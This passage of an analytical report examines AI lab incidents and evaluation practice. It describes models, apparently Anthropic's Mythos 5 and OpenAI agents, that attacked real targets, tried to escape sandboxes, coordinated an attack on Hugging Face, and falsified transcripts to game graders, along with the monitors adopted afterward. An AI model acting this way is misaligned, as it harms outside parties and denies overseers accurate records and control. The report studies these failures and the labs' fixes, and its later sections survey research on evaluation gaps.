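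These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns started partway through an attack, when a model may simply continue the text it is given, and other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, including what it means for a model to hold a belief. The case for misalignment is still strong because it rests mainly on how the models' behavior changed when researchers altered one thing at a time.

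### What each label implied

Each label points investigators toward different work, roughly as follows:

| | Operational failure | Alignment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Why was the test connected to the internet? | Why did the model carry on when the evidence suggested real targets? |
| Who investigates | Security staff and the testing partner | Researchers who study model behavior and can rerun the model |
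| What is fixed | Network isolation, instructions, monitoring, rules for partners | Training tasks and rewards |
| Which tests follow | Checks that the environment is sealed | Exercises that give a model a reason to exceed its limits |

The change of label didn't cause all of this work. In July, Anthropic had already promised more training to address Mythos 5's conduct and was talking to METR about an outside review. But the September investigation examined the model and its training in much more depth.

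The new category also led to new measurements, as Bowker and Star's work would suggest. Anthropic had described biased reasoning in earlier system cards but had not closely tracked it or measured it across training runs. Sycophancy at OpenAI had likewise been named before anyone routinely scored it. Once Anthropic built a classifier for biased reasoning, it found mild forms in roughly 2 to 4 percent of the training episodes it checked. For example, a model notices a rule, decides that the tests won't check it, and breaks it.

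The investigation also revealed a training decision that a review of network settings would have had little reason to examine. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy, so Anthropic left them out of the second. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the drop was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs.

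The company now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o when it gave users' approval more weight than testers' unease. Anthropic's evidence of a problem was weaker than it looks in hindsight, since a small drop could have been due to chance. But judging a new model against previously accepted variation makes the gradual drift that Vaughan described at NASA more likely.

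### The exercise nobody had run

Anthropic did not foresee the incidents from its existing tests. In September the company identified the gap in those tests. It had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's permitted scope.

This has a plausible professional explanation. An impossible task is useless for measuring hacking skill, because every model scores zero, but it is the most informative kind for studying conduct, because a model has to choose between giving up and breaking the rules. In later guidance, Anthropic tells outside partners to confirm that every hacking challenge has a solution, while its own alignment tests now include challenges that deliberately have none.

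Rarity doesn't explain the gap very well. Going by the British result, the chance that ten runs of a similar exercise would all go well is

$$\left(\frac{34}{43}\right)^{10}\approx 0.10$$

and for twenty runs it is about 0.01. A small trial would therefore probably have revealed the problem, if somebody had thought of the exercise. The exercise did have to run for a long time, since each of the incident runs found by Anthropic involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, but labs already ran security tests of that length.

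Anthropic has since made three new scenarios a standard part of its testing before release:

- **An impossible hacking exercise.** A misconfigured capture-the-flag task has no permitted solution, and the model can reach an imitation of the internet.
- **A task beyond the boundary.** In software and data work, the model can't finish without probing or crossing the limits of its sandbox, the isolated computer on which it works.
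- **A simplified Hugging Face incident.** The model can find notes from other agents that encourage it to attack an imitation of the site.

For the first two, the table gives the percentage of runs in which a model misbehaved. In the hacking exercise, misbehaving meant committing at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
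|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

None of the released models attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at attacked it in 38 percent of runs, which suggests that cheating during training can lead to worse behavior elsewhere.

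Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an AI auditor ran each scenario and tried to provoke bad behavior. Nobody knows how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task, arise in real use. In every run with severe harm, the model treated at least part of the situation as unreal in its reasoning, and the setting was in fact fake.

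Two comparisons support this caution. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 percent of the simulated runs but took unsanctioned actions in only 21 percent of the British institute's runs on the real internet. The two tests defined misbehavior differently, however. Opus 4.7 did better in the hacking exercise than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though it had attacked a real company in four runs. Mythos 5 looks unusually bad, but the results don't provide a reliable ranking of the other models.

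As with the missile tests over the Pacific, nobody can be sure how closely the scenarios resemble reality. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognized the test, in which case their low scores could be misleading.

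### Whether these were ordinary engineering errors

There is a good case for the original label. Anthropic still believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Engineers know how to seal a network and check it, but there is no known way to guarantee a model's conduct. The instructions were also false, and in one case the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. The models were running without the safeguards that protect released versions. Anthropic found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI likewise found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

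The main problem with this view is that all the models faced the same simulated hacking exercise, yet their rates of severe harm ranged from 12 to 82 percent. A faulty environment can't explain that difference. The engineering explanation also fits OpenAI's case less well, since its agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get online.

Both faults were necessary for harm in Anthropic's cases. Suppose that a mistake leaves one test run in 1,000 open to the internet, and that a model attacks a real target in 20 percent of those. The chance of an attack in any run is

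$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 0.20=\frac{1}{5000}$$

Making open connections ten times rarer would cut the risk to 1 in 50,000, and so would making the model ten times less likely to attack. But only the second change would still help once the model was used outside the test environment. A lab that classifies the incident as purely operational may fix the network and release the model without reducing its tendency to attack.

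The first label also suited Anthropic, which could use it to blame the equipment and contrast its incidents with OpenAI's. But commercial interest doesn't explain the whole sequence well, because Anthropic published the less flattering judgment six weeks later, before METR had reported on the incidents. The misalignment label is also useful to the company, which cites the difficulty of testing as one reason to slow AI development across the industry. Haste is a simpler explanation for the first label. Anthropic disclosed the incidents a week after starting its review, when the models' own reasoning was the easiest evidence to read.

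### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Testing partners must now verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and watch runs as they happen. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. Anthropic acknowledged that a large security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outsiders.

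OpenAI paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which addresses the failure to act on the warning in May. It is expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task and stopping.

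So both companies repaired the equipment and the training, however they first classified the problem. Anthropic says that as its models become more powerful, it won't repeat the compromise it made over Mythos 5. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if the company stated what failure rate on the new scenarios would delay a launch.

### What outside investigators can see

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

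In July OpenAI said that its models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. A lab that grades models by reading their transcripts may therefore be relying on records that the models have altered.

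The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13. The terms of their visit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they could not properly examine why nothing came of the May warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on decision-making or safety culture.

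In *METR DFIR Role*, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer (2026) is more critical, objecting that the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices with data OpenAI had assembled, and used about $400,000 in computing credits that it donated. METR took no payment. For the first two visits, the investigators had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, but they eventually received more than a thousand. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators reported no important removals beyond those they described. The criticism is more relevant to the evidence they never got to examine than to their findings.

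Anthropic's agreement with METR over its four incidents is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, starting in September, with an option to extend. METR published three other assessments of Anthropic in October and November, but not its findings on the four incidents.

The terms of those assessments varied considerably. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had far better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,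 so readers had to take much of the support for METR's conclusions on trust.

An outsider with good access can still disagree with a company's judgment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is about classification, and staff who wrote a threshold may find it hard to see other ways to read it.

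Outsiders can also compare companies, which one lab's employees can rarely do in detail. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. METR's president, Chris Painter, argued before the US Senate in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

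Staff have advantages too. They know the systems and can work for longer than six days, and Anthropic's staff ran the experiments that overturned their own first judgment. METR's researchers, several of whom came from AI labs, may also share some of the labs' assumptions. Even so, preparing for an outside review helped, because Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while collecting files for METR. To explain missing tests, an audit would need, besides transcripts of what the models did, the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed the May warning and the records of the meeting at which Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5.

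## 2023–2026: What counts of published tests and interviews with staff show

METR and Redwood Research could study one company's incident closely. Researchers have to count the tests many developers publish to learn which failures the whole industry tests for, and interview staff to learn why. Several teams did one or the other between 2023 and 2026, though none had a lab's full internal list of tests.

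### What 186 release reports contain

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, contains the largest of these counts. The count covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 contained only third-party evaluations, meaning tests by someone other than the developer. Seventeen contained only first-party evaluations, meaning tests by the developer, and 20 contained both.

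Annotators scored each report on seven kinds of social impact:

- **0:** the report contains no evaluation.
- **1:** it mentions one vaguely, as in "we check for bias".
- **2:** it gives a result but little about the method.
- **3:** it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the test.

A developer could earn a 1 for energy and money just by naming the chips it used or how long they ran. When two annotators scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85 percent of the time.

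First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The comparison is less even than it looks. The 0.77 covers everything developers published, including reports that came out months after a release. The 186 release reports alone average about 0.56. A developer that said nothing about privacy also got a 0 for it, while an outsider who never studied privacy is simply absent from the data. Of the 1,302 scores for release reports, 873 are zeros. The scores add up to about 730 points, so the average with and without the zeros is

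$$\frac{730}{1302}\approx 0.56 \qquad\qquad \frac{730}{1302-873}\approx 1.70$$

More than half of the gap between developers and outsiders therefore comes from cases where developers reported nothing. Some of the rest may exist because the researchers accepted third-party papers only if they had passed peer review.

An average over seven subjects can also hide a lot. These are the scores of four large developers:

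| Kind of impact | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
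| Data and moderation labor | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.51** | **0.74** | **1.30** | **1.18** |

Anthropic's average is

$$\frac{1.22+1.33+0.67+0+0.11+0.22+0}{7}\approx 0.51$$

Anthropic reported on hate speech and bias fairly often, but in nine releases it published nothing that counted toward its score on energy use or on the people who label data and moderate content. A company that vaguely mentioned all seven subjects in half of its reports would score about the same.

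The scores have three limits. They cover only what a company reported, and it may have run other tests without publishing the results. They rate how detailed a description is, not how sound the test is, so a careful description of the bias benchmark BBQ would earn a 3 even though BBQ scores seem to reflect reasoning more than bias. They also leave out security risks. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by METR and the British institute because these covered subjects such as biosecurity, so Anthropic's 0.51 doesn't reflect its tests for biological risk.

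### A long fall and a late rise

Reporting became less detailed as the number of models grew. The table combines the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of releases:

| Period | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
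| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The researchers found the same decline when they followed individual companies, so the arrival of new developers who publish little doesn't fully explain the lower average. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reports by Google and Anthropic followed a similar trend. New developers may also have lowered the average. Chinese developers, for example, averaged 0.31 and American ones 0.72.

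The overall score then rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, but environmental reporting did not recover at all. The third quarter had only 11 releases, so two or three thorough reports could account for much of the rise. The EU's Code of Practice came out in the same quarter and may have encouraged some companies to report more.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about the reasons. Five worked at companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society group, so only the seven at companies and nonprofits could describe a developer from the inside. One company employee said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, if they affect business figures or "if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

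Environmental costs are the study's best evidence that difficulty doesn't generally explain why developers leave measurements unpublished. Developers had measured these costs in 2022 and then stopped publishing them. One interviewee described real obstacles, such as data center operators who won't reveal a center's location, which is needed to work out how clean its electricity is. But a developer could still name its chips. Embarrassment may not be the whole explanation either, because rivals can use chips and running times to infer how large a model is.

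One interviewee said that companies played down bias because of the "current political climate". That could help explain the low bias scores of early 2025, after the change of government in Washington, but not why the score had already dropped by a third in 2024.

Sensitive content had the most consistent coverage. Interviewees said this was because companies fear for their reputation when a chatbot writes something hateful, and because hate speech is easier to define and measure than most social harms. The third-party scores support the second reason. About 51 percent of them (1,388 of 2,719) also concerned sensitive content, although university researchers don't have a chatbot's reputation to protect. That share may overstate outsiders' interest, since a leaderboard that ranks thirty models adds thirty scores. Still, outsiders seem to have tested what the available tools could measure.

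Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned data and moderation labor, and no outside source in the collection evaluated it. The researchers attribute this gap, like the one on privacy, to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is unconvincing for labor, because they list three published sets of standards for this kind of work and a developer can find out what its contractors pay. The gap resembles undone science, except that residents near a refinery could sample the air themselves, while wage records belong to the companies.

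### Tests and disclosures compared with harms

Researchers have to compare tests with harms to learn whether the missing subjects matter, because a count of reports doesn't show this. Rismani and colleagues made this comparison in theory for their 791 measures by asking which hazard each could detect, a hazard being a condition of a system that could lead to harm. About 57 percent of the measures examined the model, 43 percent its output, and 25 percent how people interact with that output (some covered more than one). One measure counts how often a model completes a sentence offensively but doesn't measure the effect on readers. The researchers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that a user later suffered, so a lab could improve every score without knowing whether anyone was better off.

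*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe with those listed in academic research and those recorded in a database of real incidents. The developers' risks, about 3,000 distinct ones, came from nearly 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on Hugging Face. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, while academics concentrated on broader effects on society. Academics as well as developers gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common in the incidents, so commercial pressure can't easily explain the gap.

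Copying may explain part of it. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that in July 2024 about 86 percent of the model cards on Hugging Face mentioned no risks. About 64,000 cards had a risk section, but those sections contained only 2,672 distinct texts, so each text appeared on about 24 cards on average. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so the largest labs may have different habits.

American law requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved had made before and afterward, and checked whether each company had disclosed that type of risk, using a standard list of 24 types. In November 2024, for instance, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company,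 Alphabet, had warned investors about. That month, changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk.

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of incidents involving system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and for 2 percent of those involving damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. They did not disclose the risk type for half of all the incidents.

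A company that warns about everything would match many incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. By chance, companies would have warned beforehand of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of harms to society. They had actually warned of 62 percent and 1 percent. The gap between system failures and harms to society also persisted within single companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it doesn't arise only because different kinds of company cause different kinds of harm.

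This is strong evidence that companies tell investors about AI harms mainly when the harms could cost the company money. It is weaker evidence about testing, because a company could test for a harm that it never mentions in a filing. The law also requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors, which explains part of the pattern. The study leaves out private companies, which included OpenAI and Anthropic for most of the period. Claude models did most of the coding, though a human coder agreed closely with them on a sample.

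One change over time is harder to attribute to the rule. Before 2024, companies had disclosed no matching risk for 85 percent of the incidents in which an AI system demeaned or stereotyped a group. Since then the figure has been 3 percent. Meta, one of the companies that disclosed such risks most, published less detail about its own bias tests over roughly the same years. A general warning is easy to write and may protect a company in court, while a published error rate gives its opponents a number to quote. That would explain the difference, but neither study tested it.

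### What labs' own papers cover

Labs also choose what to research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It identified three possible gaps: designing systems to be safe from the start, training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and the risks of AI systems interacting. None of the 80 papers was specifically about the last of these, and two years later OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face.

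The review counted only work on large-scale misuse or accidents, so it could not have identified emotional dependence as a gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used a wider definition and compared corporate with academic papers on generative AI. Four percent of the corporate papers and 6 percent of the academic ones covered high-risk areas of use. Six corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with users' behavior, and none dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. A newer count would include at least one such study, OpenAI's trial with MIT.

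The review blames commercial motives and ideology for the direction of corporate research. Its numbers only partly support this, because academics face different pressures and hardly studied these subjects either. They may have lacked the data, since the companies hold the conversations, or they may have worked from the same list of topics.

A lab could defend all these gaps by saying that it had compared the harms and put the worst first. It should then be able to explain why it left out the others, because without that explanation outsiders can't tell whether it ranked the harms or chose them out of habit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they documented their reasons for excluding a risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 percent. Meta and OpenAI published criteria for including a risk but didn't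 explain why the excluded risks failed to meet them.

### What incident databases leave out

Several of these comparisons rely on databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and researchers compile mostly from news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it enters such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database's compilers then have to find the report, and the event has to fit their definition of an incident.

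The filters multiply. Suppose that a shocking chatbot reply has an 80 percent chance of passing each one, and a slow harm half that chance. If the filters are independent, the chances of passing all six are

$$0.8^6\approx 0.26 \qquad\qquad 0.4^6\approx 0.004$$

The slow harm was half as likely to pass each filter, so it is 1/64 as likely to appear in the database.

The way databases define an incident makes this worse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. Someone who loses touch with friends over eight months therefore has no date to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reviews 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that dependence and subtle persuasion are probably undercounted for this reason. Its cases also all come from adults,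 such as journalists and lawyers, rather than from children.

Trends in incident reports are unreliable too. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insuring AI systems, public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. Incident data usually reflect how people report more than what happens, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Counts also vary by country. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9 percent of the incidents in one database were American and 5.9 percent Chinese.

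Fraud victims complain, so comparing tests with incidents can reveal that labs neglect fraud. The comparison tends to miss slow harms, because both the tests and the incident databases favor sudden ones. It also can't show whether labs are right to spend so much on testing for biological attacks, since the databases don't include catastrophes that haven't happened.

### Pressure on people who test

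Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw means redesigning a finished product. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defending team should be allowed to win. Another had found a way to pause the sensors behind a weather-forecasting system, a weakness the defenders couldn't fix, and managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The interviews give only the testers' side, and a manager may have good reasons to stop an attack on working equipment. But both stories fit the general problem that a late discovery burdens whoever has to act on it.

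An engineer at an online shop said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant firm on safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. The engineer described the incentive very directly, but this is one person's account of one company.

Other interviews show how fixed categories limit what testers look for. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. At a social media company, each tester monitored an assigned set of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those sets. Such lists would miss a polite reply that isolates a lonely user, because it contains no banned word. The lists come partly from the authorities, so they also show how effectively a legal duty can direct testing, for better or worse.

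Professional background affected testing in less obvious ways. One participant thought that red teamers who worked closely with the developers tended to attack the model in ways the developers already expected. At a company building a therapy chatbot, psychologists supplied standard questionnaires, but the staff shortened them because users grew confused or impatient when a machine asked the questions. Hiring clinicians therefore doesn't guarantee a good test, because methods that work in a clinic may not work in a chatbot.

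The 17 participants had an average age of 26, and more than half had done this work for under a year. Several were university researchers, and the products ranged from fashion to geology. Ren and colleagues therefore describe pressures that can occur in organizations using generative AI, but not how common they are at the leading labs.

### Ethics work as a chore

For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who build or study technology, mostly in North America and Europe, between 2021 and 2023. Many corporate engineers described ethics questionnaires and model cards as paperwork they had to get through before a release. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release steps, and her colleagues left the task to her from then on.

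Some staff tried to raise the status of this work by making it numerical. One engineer complained that a model card was subjective because another person might answer its questions differently. His team was automating the answers with software that he described as "objectively looking at" the model and its data. Porter described the same preference for impersonal rules among American officials. Automation makes cards easier to compare, but it may leave out questions that the software can't answer.

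The same study shows what can happen to a concern that isn't backed by numbers. A woman of color working on a virtual reality product noticed that it gave her white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colors, first citing research on how diversity attracts customers and then describing her own experience. Her colleagues told her that nobody had asked for that, and they made the hands gray. Widder argues that relying on numbers for authority makes personal experience count for less. One employee's reaction doesn't show how many customers mind, but a short survey of users could easily have measured that, and the study doesn't mention one.

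Widder did not use a fixed set of questions, and the participants included activists and people who make deepfakes, so the 75 interviews can't provide a rate for AI labs either. Ren and colleagues summarize research by Ali and colleagues that describes similar pressures on ethics staff in companies. These staff struggled to put ethics first when a launch was near and to express it in the metrics their employers tracked. Reorganizations also broke up the working relationships they depended on and erased what earlier teams had learned. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who likewise said that organizations put speed ahead of ethical reflection.

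### Disputes over research and staff

Employees and companies sometimes disagree in public about whether a company is suppressing inconvenient work. The best-documented case is still Google's objection to "Stochastic Parrots", which the company attributed to a rushed review and missing citations. Google featured model cards, an idea from an earlier paper by Mitchell, Gebru and others, on its blog, but Widder found no such post about "Stochastic Parrots". This suggests that Google was more welcoming to ethics research that gave its engineers a form to fill in than to research that questioned the size of its models, but it doesn't settle whether Google suppressed the paper.

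Microsoft faced criticism in 2023 for laying off one of its AI ethics teams. It replied that it had broken up the central team and moved members into the groups that build its products. Either arrangement can work. A central team can compare products, while specialists inside a product group hear about problems earlier but report to managers with a launch date. Judging how much the reorganization changed would require knowing how many staff stayed and whether any of them could delay a release.

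Some missing results are published late rather than suppressed. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model's release, and that environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also came out late. By then, customers had already chosen a model. OpenAI also published its research on emotional dependence, and Anthropic published the finding that its own models had acted recklessly. These examples are evidence against a general policy of hiding bad news, though outsiders don't know about studies that stayed secret.

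### Which explanation each finding supports

| Explanation | Findings in its favor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Developers stopped publishing environmental costs they had once reported; managers pressed testers to go easy; filings cover harms that cost the company money | Few interviews come from leading labs, and secrecy toward rivals could explain some silence |
| Disciplinary training | Engineers prefer questions that software can answer; testers close to developers try predictable attacks | The evidence is a handful of anecdotes |
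| Shared categories | Thousands of model cards repeat the same risk sections; keyword lists set the limits of testing; developers and academics both neglect fraud | Copying a list may just save time |
| Difficulty of measurement | Outsiders also concentrate on hate speech; energy figures depend on data that suppliers withhold | It doesn't explain silence about chips or wages |
| Justified priority | Large labs test heavily for severe risks that the social-impact scores leave out | Most companies don't explain why they exclude a risk |

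The studies' comparisons of one company over time separate changes in its behavior from the arrival of new companies. Their comparisons of developers with outsiders help separate commercial pressure from the difficulty of testing, because outsiders face the same difficulty without that pressure. But most of the evidence fits at least two explanations, and none of these studies includes the comparisons that would best separate them.

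Researchers have tested the influence of disciplinary training less rigorously than other influences. Even Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community closely, did not trace any evaluation to its designer's background. Researchers could give the same 200 transcripts to security engineers, machine learning researchers and clinical psychologists, and ask each group to design an evaluation with the same budget. If the evaluations were very similar, training would matter less than the labs' critics suppose.

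The same experiment could measure how hard each risk is to test for. A funder could pay independent teams equally to build a test for a risk that labs track and for one they don't, then compare how well each test predicts behavior in real use. If the untracked risk proved harder to test for, the labs' neglect would look more reasonable.

Europe's Code of Practice offers a natural experiment on how incentives and categories affect what companies report. Some companies signed it and Meta refused, so researchers could compare how much each reported on manipulation before and after July 2025. Companies that chose to sign may have planned to report more anyway, so the comparison would need several years of earlier reports.

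Testing for justified priority requires documents that only the labs have, such as records of how they compared harms before choosing their tests. It also requires a list of the tests they ran but didn't publish. The interviewers for the 2026 conference paper planned to ask developers which tests these were and why any results had stayed internal, but the published findings don't include a list.
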